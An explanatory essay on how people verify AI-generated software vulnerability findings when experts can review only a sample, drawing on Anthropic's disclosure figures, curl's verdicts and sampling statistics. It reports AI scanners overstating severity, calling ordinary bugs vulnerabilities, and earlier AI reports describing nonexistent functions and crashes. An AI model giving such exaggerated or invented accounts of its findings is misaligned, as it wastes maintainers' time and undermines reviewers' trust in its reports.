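# Verifying AI-generated findings when people can check only a sample

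## Why AI findings outnumber the people who can check them

In software security, triage is the expert review that decides whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. For most of the field's history, triage could keep up because flaws were hard to find, but that changed in 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the company that makes the Claude AI models, identifies the bottleneck as the human capacity to verify, report and fix what AI has already found. An AI system can now produce tens of thousands of suspected flaws in a few months. Experts can check only a fraction of them, so any statement about the whole output has to be based on that fraction.

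Anthropic's programme is a good place to study the problem because the company publishes running counts of this process. It uses its models, mainly Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that does harm when someone exploits it. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's vulnerability database, defines that harm as damage to confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone alters data) or availability (the system stops working). Many bugs do none of these and so are not vulnerabilities. A proof of concept is an input or small program that triggers the flaw, which is the most direct way to show that it exists. Severity rates a vulnerability's impact as critical, high, medium or low.

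A CVE record is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The catalogue holds one record per vulnerability, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, so two people who cite the same number know they mean the same flaw.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to the people who can fix it and withholding the details until a fix is out or a deadline passes. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers less time for each report sent on or after 1 January 2027, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest.

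A finding is one claim by an AI system that a particular piece of software has a particular flaw. It is a candidate until a person has reviewed it. A reviewer is a security expert who performs triage, here usually at an outside firm. A confirmed finding is one that a reviewer has judged to be a real vulnerability. The maintainer is the person responsible for the software, who receives the report and decides whether to fix anything.

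An invented example illustrates most of the remaining terms, which come from statistics. Suppose a program contains 50 real vulnerabilities. An AI system first marks 400 suspicious places in the code, and 40 of them are real vulnerabilities. The base rate, the share of marked places that are real vulnerabilities before any filtering or review, is 40 out of 400, or 10%. The system then drops the weaker candidates and reports 40 findings, of which 30 are real. Its precision, the share of reported findings that are real, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the program's real vulnerabilities that it reported, is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

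The population is the whole set that someone wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every finding an AI system has produced. The sample is the part that people examined. Reviewers can measure precision within a sample simply by checking everything in it. Recall is harder, since it depends on flaws that nobody reported. (One trap for readers of Anthropic's figures: the company uses "true positive rate" for precision among reviewed findings, whereas statisticians normally use that phrase for recall.)

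### One finding, from model to patch

wolfSSL is a code library that other programs use to encrypt their connections. In March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reported a flaw in the way it handles certificates, the digital documents that vouch for the identity of a website or server. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the public record of this finding, traces the mistake to a single function. A certificate can carry a field that identifies whoever issued it, and the function copied that field into a block of memory of fixed size. Before copying, it checked a length. But it checked the length of one small part of the field, typically about 20 bytes, and then copied the whole field, which could run to thousands.

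An attacker could therefore write a certificate with a short identifier and an enormous issuer name. The certificate would pass the check, and the copy would run about 4,000 bytes past the end of the block, overwriting adjacent memory. That crashes the program at the least, and might give the attacker a way into the system. The test that wolfSSL later added builds such a certificate by padding a web address with 4,000 copies of the letter Z, and a proof of concept for this flaw need not be much more complicated.

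Claude rated the finding high severity. The finding then went to Calif, one of six outside security firms that Anthropic has engaged. According to the programme's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the firm's job at this stage is to reproduce the issue, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainer. Calif judged the vulnerability real and rated it medium. No reason for the lower rating is public, but an ordinary encrypted connection never reaches the faulty code. The flaw affects only programs that read an untrusted certificate and then re-encode or re-sign it, as some traffic-inspection tools do.

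wolfSSL received Calif's report on 27 March and acknowledged it the same day. On 3 April, the developers merged a fix that checks the length actually copied. They released the patch on 8 April, and the public advisory, CVE-2026-5447, followed a day later. wolfSSL rated the flaw medium severity. Anthropic published the details on 21 May.

wolfSSL shows roughly how the process works when everything goes well. It has paid staff, tests its code with several AI tools of its own and puts its average time from report to fix at 36 hours. It credits Mythos Preview with findings that all its other testing had missed and that led to eight CVE records. A volunteer project with one or two maintainers is in a very different position. Anthropic's own average time to a patch for critical or high-severity findings was two weeks in May.

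In the standard process described in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a finder reports a vulnerability, and the vendor or a coordinating body then validates it. Anthropic takes the unusual step of paying Calif for a round of validation before the report goes out. This spares maintainers false alarms, but it means findings queue for review before they are reported.

### The counts

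The two review counts for May in the table come from SecurityWeek's *Anthropic: Mythos Detected 23,000 Potential Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects*. The May patch figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post that copied the dashboard's text at the time. The other May figures come from Anthropic's update, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself. The last two rows are calculated from the other rows.

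| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not reviewed by the firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |
| Share reviewed | 8.3% | 16.8% |

Over 164 days, the firms more than tripled the number of findings they had reviewed, and the reviewed share doubled. The number of unreviewed findings still grew by half, because the models added about 91 findings a day while the firms reviewed about 27. At that pace, the firms would need a little over three years to review the November backlog, even if the models produced no more findings.

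That estimate includes findings that Anthropic sends directly to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them unchecked. Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings this way by 2 November. Excluding them shortens the estimated wait to just under three years, but leaves the maintainers to do the checking. Some of the remaining findings are surely duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the November totals fell below October's because many reported findings had turned out to duplicate others from Anthropic.

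The May and November totals are also not perfectly comparable, because the May total covers only Mythos Preview, while the November total includes other Claude models. The daily average hides a jump. The total was 26,153 in September, when Garrity (2026) examined the figures for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so about four fifths of the increase since May reached the dashboard after that. Anthropic updates its public figures in batches, so the jump may reflect the timing of those updates as much as the speed of the models. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the reviewers are catching up.

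Confirmed findings also wait to be reported and then to be patched. Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, only 1,862 had reached maintainers through the firms. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic attributes many of the delays to limited capacity. Most of the reports maintainers received, 3,225 of 5,087 (63%), came directly rather than through the firms, even though Anthropic's disclosure policy describes human-reviewed reports as the general practice. Maintainers had released patches for 629 of the 5,087. In May, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

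Fewer findings remain at each step of the pipeline, but those that drop out are not necessarily false. Most are missing from the confirmed total because nobody at the firms has looked at them. Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they did examine, where "confirmed" includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The findings they examined were not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look critical or high-severity.

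### The same shortage elsewhere

The maintainers' accounts make it hard to believe that AI findings outnumber the people who can check them only because Anthropic pointed a powerful model at more than 1,000 projects and hired too few reviewers.

The best-known example comes from Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations. curl's trouble with AI began with bad reports, which described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened, and the project stopped paying rewards for reports at the start of February 2026. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that the reports became good around March, but this did not ease the workload. In May, security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and most were long and detailed (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, 2026). A maintainer can often reject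 a nonsense report quickly but has to investigate a plausible one. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, puts the time to assess an issue at hours to days, with better reports taking longer, while the fix is usually quick. The slides list some thirty other projects under the same load, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Django.

The slides also include a calculation from Contrast Security, which sells security tools and so has some commercial interest in the result. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, which is optimistic given curl's experience, triage would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

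Filippo Valsorda, a former lead of the security team for the programming language Go, doubts that recruiting more reviewers would solve the problem. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that the bottleneck is now working out which issues are real, and that outsiders can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them. If a stranger says a finding is real, the maintainer still has to check that claim. Valsorda at first thought curl went too far when it suspended its channels for vulnerability reports for a month, but he then could not find a good argument that answering such reports was the best way to protect users.

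AI is producing reports faster than many projects can handle, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), which points to Firefox, where developers fixed 423 security bugs in April alone. Epoch AI, a research group, counted published CVE records from 21 major organisations and found that the number of critical and high-severity records in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before the announcement of Mythos Preview. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft, in a pilot with six open-source projects, cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports.

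The surge in findings may not last, because these bugs were already in the code and each fix leaves one fewer to find. Stenberg expects the surge to slow eventually, though he expects the load to grow first. He also notes that new findings tend to be less serious.

### Triage as scalable oversight

AI researchers named this kind of problem "scalable oversight" before anyone faced it at this scale. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) listed it among its research problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarizes the 2016 meaning as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively when training an AI model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) instead focused on the difficulty of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most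 of the skills the task requires. A broad modern usage of the term covers both problems and refers to methods for supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided.

Triage closely matches the older idea, except that people are checking a model's output rather than training the model. Oversight is limited because there are too few experts to check all 37,966 findings. An expert with enough time can usually settle the wolfSSL finding by comparing the length the code checks with the length it copies, then building an oversized certificate to see what happens.

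The 2022 definition fits less well. Mythos Preview outperformed wolfSSL's engineers and tools at finding these flaws, but human experts can still judge a flaw that someone else has pointed out, which is easier than finding one. If AI systems begin to produce findings that no available expert can confirm or refute, adding reviewers will not be enough. Oversight experiments mostly try to imitate this harder problem.

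Oversight research has concentrated on AI work that is too hard for people to judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the study of how less capable systems might oversee more capable ones, for instance through debates between AI systems. Researchers have paid less attention to a problem that sounds easier, where people can judge the work but there is far too much of it. *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a leading AI company using the proposed oversight protocols in production.

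## What counts as a confirmed finding

A finding is valid if it describes the software correctly and the flaw is a vulnerability. Many findings describe the code correctly but mistake an ordinary bug for a vulnerability. For example, wolfSSL's certificate function copied more data than it had room for, but that would be an ordinary bug if no program ever passed the function a certificate from an untrusted source.

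Nobody can observe a finding's validity directly, so people use other tests. From most to least mechanical, these are a machine-checked proof, a crash caught by a memory checker, a working exploit, a reviewer's judgement, a maintainer's acceptance and a shipped patch. The mechanical tests are seldom wrong about what the software does, but they help much less in judging whether that behaviour matters, which depends on who uses the software and how.

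### Proofs

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language so that a program called a proof checker can verify every step. People need to check only that the statement proved is the one they intended. That statement may be a few lines long even when the proof runs to thousands.

In security, these proofs usually establish that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. For the wolfSSL function, the proof should show that the copied data fits in its block of memory for every possible certificate. An AI system could instead prove that the data fits for every certificate whose issuer field is no larger than the block. The proof checker would accept this because the statement is true, but the statement excludes the certificates an attacker would write. A careful reader would notice the gap in such a short statement. The statement for a large program can be long, and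 it rests on assumptions about the processor, the compiler and the attacker that somebody also has to check.

### Crashes

Most of the published CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard concern memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. AddressSanitizer, a tool included with the main C and C++ compilers, catches many of these errors as they happen. It surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden guard zone, marks blocks as forbidden once the program releases them, and keeps a map of which bytes the program may use. It also adds a check before each read and write. If the program touches a forbidden byte, AddressSanitizer stops it and prints the kind of error and the line of code responsible. In wolfSSL's case, the oversized copy would hit the guard zone at the first byte past the end of the block.

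An AddressSanitizer report shows whether a program misused memory on a particular run, and false alarms are very rare. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, a model older than Mythos Preview. Mozilla confirmed all 112 as bugs but treated only 22 as security-sensitive. Anthropic credited AddressSanitizer with separating the real errors from invented ones.

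AddressSanitizer cannot show whether an attacker can reach the flaw. Testers often call a single internal function directly, with any input they choose. If they gave wolfSSL's function an oversized certificate, it would fail every time, but an ordinary encrypted connection never calls that function. Someone still has to trace a path from attacker-controlled data, such as a file or a network message, to the faulty line, and check that nothing along the way rejects the data. One finding on the dashboard, in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, is titled "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827". That file is part of the memory checker, so the title records where the checker caught the error but not what an attacker could do with it.

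AddressSanitizer also misses some memory errors. A stray write that jumps over the guard zone and lands in another valid block goes undetected, and the tool can check only the inputs that someone tries. Many serious flaws involve no misuse of memory. For example, one record on the dashboard describes a way to log in to the chat server Rocket.Chat as an administrator without a password. Stenberg counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl so far in 2026 and estimates that a memory-safe programming language, which rules out memory errors, would have prevented 14 of them, so a memory checker would be little help with the other 67.

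### Exploits

A working exploit gains something for the attacker, so it comes closer to showing that a flaw is dangerous. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported CVE-2026-92392, a flaw in how curl handles uploads, and supplied an environment in which the curl team could reproduce it. curl kept using a block of memory after releasing it. Stenberg explains that a malicious server could fill that block with its own data and make curl run the attacker's code. His team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

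The attack needs a good deal of luck or preparation. The victim has to upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, and the attacker has to know the victim's processor type and match a pattern of memory use that varies between Linux distributions. Stenberg expects most attempts to end in a crash. An exploit therefore shows that an attack is possible on one set-up, but it can make the danger on other set-ups seem greater than it is. The lack of an exploit is weak evidence that an attack is impossible, since perhaps nobody has tried hard enough to build one.

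An exploit can also run perfectly but demonstrate behaviour that the developers already know about and accept. For example, curl often receives reports of strange behaviour that its documentation describes or warns against.

### Reviewers, maintainers and patches

Reviewers at the outside firms can judge what the mechanical tests leave out, such as whether an attacker could reach the flaw, but they are less likely than the maintainer to know what the software is supposed to do. This matters for Anthropic's headline rate of 94.2%, because it includes findings that the maintainer will probably mark "won't fix". These are real bugs that fall outside the project's threat model (the set of attacks it aims to defend against) or sit in code that programs don't normally reach. Many maintainers would not call such bugs vulnerabilities.

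Anthropic counts findings that maintainers may later dispute because the firms give their verdicts first, and Anthropic learns what the maintainer thinks only after the report has gone out. It also warns that a firm can wrongly pass or reject a finding. So the 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings in which a firm saw a real flaw. The share that maintainers would call vulnerabilities must be lower, unless they agree with the firms on almost every finding.

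Maintainers know the software best. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security team investigates each report, accepts or rejects it, and explains any rejection. But Stenberg (2026) notes in *a CVE dispute* that his team does not know how people use curl, so it rates each problem from curl's own point of view, and an affected user might rate it differently. Anthropic's dashboard lists 3,635 findings as "acknowledged by maintainer", which means only that the maintainer responded to the report, not that they accepted the finding.

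A shipped patch is stronger evidence of acceptance, because somebody thought the problem was worth changing the code to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to the programme's impact than the number of confirmed findings, though a slow one. But patches are an imperfect test of whether a finding is valid, since maintainers also patch ordinary bugs, and a real vulnerability can go unpatched for months because the maintainer is busy. A patch may also fix only part of the problem. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says researchers now run AI tools on each new set of curl fixes to look for problems that remain.

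### The curl findings

curl shows how far these tests can disagree, because Stenberg publishes his team's verdicts on whole batches of AI findings. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl and sent him the results. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", and the only thing that had confirmed them was the AI itself, as Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, remarks with some amusement. His security team spent several hours on the five. They accepted one as a vulnerability, with low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, since they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already sets out. The same report contained about twenty bugs that the model had not called vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms among them.

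*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a larger batch, which arrived after curl enrolled in OSS-Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, the curl team received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low by Anthropic's analysis. Many came with a proof of concept and a suggested patch. The table gives the curl team's verdicts on both batches.

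| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |

The fix proposed in one of the four November findings in the bottom row would have replaced correct code in curl with a version that introduced the vulnerability the finding described.

By these verdicts, 41 of the 45 November findings (91%) identified a real problem, and 5 of the 45 (11%) identified a vulnerability. Both percentages describe the batch fairly. The 91% figure is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, where some of the 36 ordinary bugs would probably have counted as confirmed because the dashboard's definition includes bugs outside a project's threat model.

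The 11% doesn't apply to the dashboard, though, because the outside firms prioritize findings that look critical or high-severity, and this batch contained none. curl is also one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so most of its easier vulnerabilities are already gone.

The maintainers' standard has also changed. Stenberg wrote in October that he intended to decline more reports of minor flaws, many of which depend on unlikely combinations of options. His team had considered dismissing every low-severity report but decided against it because the CVE programme has an appeals process, and somebody else would issue a CVE record for a real vulnerability if curl refused to. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that curl's label for reports it does not accept as vulnerabilities covers both problems with no security risk and those with a risk too small to count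 as low. Anyone may argue for a different verdict. But a finding that curl would have accepted as a vulnerability in the spring could be classed as an ordinary bug by November with no change to the code, so the share of findings confirmed partly depends on how much work the maintainers can handle.

Around the middle of 2025, about 20% of the reports curl received from all sources were worthless AI output and only about 5% were valid, according to the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026). *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the confirmed share had recovered to 15% or 16% by April 2026. Ordinary bugs made up about 43% of reports earlier in 2026. These figures suggest that roughly four reports in ten were neither a vulnerability nor a bug, compared with four in 45 in Anthropic's November batch.

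So the batch contained far less rubbish than usual but far more exaggeration. Stenberg concludes that the findings were high quality but the reports were "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". In *ignore the slop* (2026), he writes that AI systems, like human reporters, are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. In the week to 21 November, curl received eight new reports and confirmed none of them as a vulnerability. Another 25 low-severity findings from OSS-Scanner arrived in the week to 5 December, and the team postponed them until after its next release.

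### Withdrawn and duplicate findings

The May result at curl also added to wider doubts about Anthropic's figures. In September, Garrity examined the programme's public ledger, which lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details, so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered them. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries and two duplicates, compared with 202 that maintainers had fixed. He thought these counts were hard to reconcile with the confirmed share at the time, 91.4%, and that they resembled curl's experience.

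That comparison is weaker than it looks, because entries can be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to validity. Anthropic defines a withdrawn entry as one that is no longer active, for example because Anthropic retracted the finding, the finding duplicated a known issue, or an edit to the details produced a new hash and a new entry. Even correcting a spelling in the description would change the hash. At the time, 245 of the ledger's 2,736 entries (9%) were withdrawn. Even if all 245 were false, they would not contradict the firms' rate, because the ledger also includes findings that went straight to maintainers without a firm's review. The number of fixed findings is also a poor measure of validity, since it depends mainly on how quickly maintainers release patches.

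Garrity still has a point about what outsiders can verify. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing its details, the ledger shows only the hash and a date, so outsiders can't tell a false finding from an edited one. Anthropic could answer most of this objection by publishing the reason for every withdrawal.

A duplicate finding can still be valid. A model that finds a bug someone else has already reported has read the code correctly but has not improved anyone's security. Anthropic counts these findings as confirmed. When it removed duplicates among its own reports from the November counts, the totals that fell were those for findings reported to maintainers, acknowledged by them and sent to them directly. The 6,009 confirmed findings therefore probably represent fewer than 6,009 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

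Searching vulnerability databases will not reveal every duplicate. Ding and colleagues note that projects often fix vulnerabilities without a CVE record or any public notice, so an AI system can present an old flaw as a new discovery. A reviewer who runs the proof of concept on the current version of the software should catch this, because the flaw will no longer be there.

### Verdicts from 101 projects

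Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied maintainers' verdicts on a much larger scale than curl alone. They drew 100 projects at random from 376 popular ones on GitHub, added the Linux kernel, and collected 120,918 bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026. An AI model labelled each report and the maintainers' replies to it. A second model repeated the labelling, and three human reviewers settled disagreements between the two models.

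The researchers counted a report as valid if maintainers confirmed the bug, invalid if they rejected it, and uncertain if they did neither. Maintainers confirmed or rejected the bug in 68,773 reports (57%). AI played some part in 3,000 of all the reports. In most of these it helped with a problem that a person had run into, but in 396 it discovered the bug itself.

Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter to allow for differences between projects and periods. Among reports with a definite verdict, those involving AI were about as likely to be valid as the others. Maintainers confirmed AI-discovered bugs about 11 percentage points less often, but did not reject them significantly more often. They left 62% of them without a verdict. The researchers suggest that these reports often describe subtle or theoretical flaws, which take longer to investigate.

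In the study, among AI-involved reports with a definite verdict, the valid share rose by about five percentage points a quarter. Over the same period, the share of AI-involved reports with no verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. Better models probably explain part of the rise in the valid share, but some of it could come from a change in which reports maintainers judge.

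The results support the mechanical tests. When AI had helped to reproduce the failure, the odds of a valid verdict were 2.25 times as high as without that help, while help with writing the report made no significant difference. This is only an association, and bugs that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to confirm. Maintainers still have to check an AI system's reproduction. In a small sample, they rejected 24% of the AI-generated scripts and inputs meant to trigger a bug, compared with 5% of the others.

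All these results concern bugs in general. Many projects ask people to report serious vulnerabilities privately, so a study of public reports will miss them. The study is therefore better evidence on whether AI systems report real flaws than on whether they can recognise a vulnerability, which is where the curl findings fell short.

Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs, following the practices that their data favoured. When they wrote up their results, maintainers had accepted 37, rejected two and not yet decided on 14. Of the decided reports, 95% were valid. The share across all 53 could range from 70%, if the remaining 14 are all false, to 96%, if they are all real.

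## How to choose which findings to check

People check AI findings to get dangerous flaws fixed, which favours starting with whatever looks most dangerous, and to learn how far they can trust the unchecked findings, which favours picking at random. When reviewers can't check everything, the order of review affects both which flaws get fixed and what anyone can conclude about the rest. By November, the outside firms had reached only about a sixth of Anthropic's findings.

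### The order in Anthropic's programme

Anthropic sends the highest-severity bugs Claude finds to professional reviewers first, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The severity ratings at that stage are mainly Claude's own estimates, so they largely determine which of its findings people examine. The table shows how far reviewers had got by 22 May.

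| Claude's rating | Findings | Reviewed | Share reviewed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high | 6,202 | 1,752 | 28.2% | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Medium or low | 16,817 | about 148 | 0.9% | about 139 (94%) |

The top row comes from Anthropic's May update. The bottom row is the top row subtracted from the totals for all severities in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. The update includes a few findings that Anthropic reviewed itself, but the totals cover only the outside firms, so the firms must have reviewed slightly more than 148 of the lower-rated findings. Even so, reviewers had reviewed more than a quarter of the findings rated critical or high and fewer than one in a hundred of the others.

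The firms have since looked at more medium-rated findings, but hardly any low-rated ones. In November, Anthropic's dashboard compared Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. Claude had rated 1,430 of these critical or high, 404 medium and 34 low.

The order of review probably depends on how many reports maintainers can handle, as well as on severity. Anthropic's disclosure policy is to pace its reports to what maintainers can absorb, and to try to agree on a rate with a project before sending it a large number. If a project can handle only five findings this month, there is little point in reviewing fifty for it.

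### Verification bias

Verification bias, a term from medicine, is the distortion that arises when the chance of being checked depends on the expected result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which shows whether a man has cancer, only to men whose PSA level is above some threshold. They learn little about cancer in men below it, so the test can seem to catch a larger share of cancers than it does. Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

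In Anthropic's programme, a finding's chance of being checked depends on its severity rating. If high-rated findings are more likely to be real than the others, the confirmed share of reviewed findings overstates the share of all findings that are real. Echo, the software supply chain company that compiled the figures Help Net Security published, raises this objection to the 90.8% of reviewed findings that the firms had confirmed by May, suggesting that the figure may describe only the best candidates.

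The objection is sound, but the bias could go in either direction. Among the few lower-rated findings that reviewers saw in May, the confirmed share was slightly higher than among the high-rated ones. In curl's November batch, which contained no high-rated findings, 41 of 45 described a real problem. So there is no sign yet that the lower-rated findings are mostly false. But 148 findings are limited evidence about 16,817, especially when nobody has said why reviewers picked those 148.

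A related distortion, differential verification, occurs when different cases get different checks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans, 57 had the more reliable test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether any evidence of a clot appeared during follow-up. Combining the firms' verdicts on Anthropic's findings with those of maintainers, who are often stricter, would make the confirmed share hard to interpret for the same reason.

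### Five ways to choose

Worst-first review is still a sensible way to run a safety programme. In May, 62.4% of the high-rated findings that reviewers examined turned out to be critical or high, and an attacker with a similar model might also find those flaws. If the ratings are roughly right, worst-first review leaves the fewest serious flaws unreviewed. But it measures only the findings that reviewers reach, and a serious flaw that the model underrated may remain unreviewed indefinitely.

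A simple random sample gives every finding the same chance of selection, so reviewers can estimate the precision of the whole queue without knowing anything about the findings beforehand. In May, however, random sampling would have sent about 73% of reviews to medium- and low-rated findings, delaying the review of serious flaws.

To take a stratified sample, reviewers divide the queue into subgroups, called strata, and draw findings at random from each. The severity ratings are an obvious basis for the strata. Reviewers get a separate estimate for each stratum and can combine the estimates, weighted by stratum size. The number of flaws left unfixed depends on how many reviews go to the high-rated stratum. The estimates are valid even if the ratings are inaccurate, because the draw within each stratum is random. Poor ratings only make the strata less useful. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical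 Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI models' stated confidence in their answers, which is often too high.

*Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes an audit of the labels an AI had given to 19,405 research papers. The researchers drew a sample of 1,000 papers to match the mix of sources in the whole collection, and the person checking them could not see the AI's labels. Security reviewers have to read the AI's claim to test it, but a firm could at least hide the AI's severity rating until the reviewer had chosen their own.

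A cluster sample draws whole groups, such as all the findings in 30 randomly chosen projects. This saves effort because a reviewer has to build each program and learn how people use it only once. Reviewers can also use the sample to estimate the precision of the whole queue, though usually less exactly than with the same number of findings drawn individually. Because they check only the chosen projects at first, they won't get to serious flaws in the other projects until later.

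In a sequential design, reviewers check findings one at a time or in small groups and follow a rule about when to stop. Factories use such rules to accept or reject a shipment after inspecting a few items. A maintainer could check a batch of findings in random order and send it back if the first five all proved false. A batch in which 90% of findings are real would fail this test about once in 100,000 times. If only 20% were real, it would fail about a third of the time, so the rule would need later stopping points to catch the other bad batches. A sequential design can show with very few checks whether a batch is worth reading, but any real vulnerabilities in a rejected batch stay unfixed. It also gives a poor estimate of precision (the share of findings that are real), since the maintainer stops when the results look extreme. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language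 Model Updates* (2026) shows that the best checks for reaching a decision can differ from the best ones for estimating precisely.

### Weighting the findings that were checked

Designs that favour some findings can still produce a fair estimate if reviewers know how strongly they favoured each one. A finding's inclusion probability is the chance that the design selects it. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two American statisticians published in 1952, divides each result by this probability:

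$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if finding $i$ is real and 0 if it is false, $\pi_i$ is its inclusion probability, and $\hat{T}$ is the estimated number of real findings in the whole queue. Dividing $\hat{T}$ by the size of the queue gives the estimated precision.

A selected finding that proves real counts ten times if its chance of selection was one in ten, for itself and nine others that weren't selected. This estimate of the number of real findings is right on average because each real finding has a chance $\pi_i$ of being selected and adds $1/\pi_i$ to the total when it is, so its average contribution is exactly one.

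The May figures show how much the weights can vary. If reviewers had drawn at random within each row of the table, each high-rated finding they reviewed would represent about 3.5 findings, and each lower-rated one about 114. The 148 reviews of lower-rated findings would therefore determine most of the weighted precision, which would be 93.0%, compared with 90.8% unweighted. Reviewers did not draw at random, so 93.0% is only an illustration.

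If reviewers check findings strictly in worst-first order, those at the back of the queue have no chance of selection. Weighting cannot correct for this, because no reviewed finding represents them. Every finding therefore needs some chance of selection. That chance should not be too small, because a finding that was unlikely to be selected gets a very large weight and could swing the whole estimate.

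### Dividing the checks between strata

*TS-Neyman* (2026) describes Neyman allocation, the classic method, dating from 1934, for dividing checks among the strata of a stratified sample. Each stratum gets checks in proportion to $N_h S_h$, where $N_h$ is the number of items in the stratum and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the results within it. For a given number of checks, this produces the most precise overall estimate.

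The standard deviation of a real-or-false verdict is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the stratum's precision. It is 0.5 when half the findings are real, 0.3 when 90% are, and zero when all of them are. If reviewers already know that nearly everything in a stratum is real, checking more of it will teach them little. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) gives an extreme case, a dataset in which human verdicts did not vary within any of the five lowest-scoring strata, so human effort was better used on the others.

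Nobody knows how much the results in a stratum vary until people have checked some of its findings. If the first few checks happen to give mixed results, a rule that relies on them will waste effort on that stratum. The algorithm in *TS-Neyman* allows for this by continuing to sample from strata whose variability is still uncertain.

Neyman allocation often improves only slightly on matching the checks to the strata's sizes. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of multiple-choice questions, with 200 checks per audit. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of checks, 2.46 when the checks matched the strata's sizes, and 2.41 under Neyman allocation, even with the true variances. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considered an AI judge that predicted human verdicts very well in one of two strata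 and poorly in the other. Sampling the two strata at different rates reduced the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%.

Neyman allocation also treats every finding as equally important, so in a queue like Anthropic's it would send most reviews to lower-rated findings. If serious flaws matter more, a programme could measure, for example, the total harm from real vulnerabilities instead of their number.

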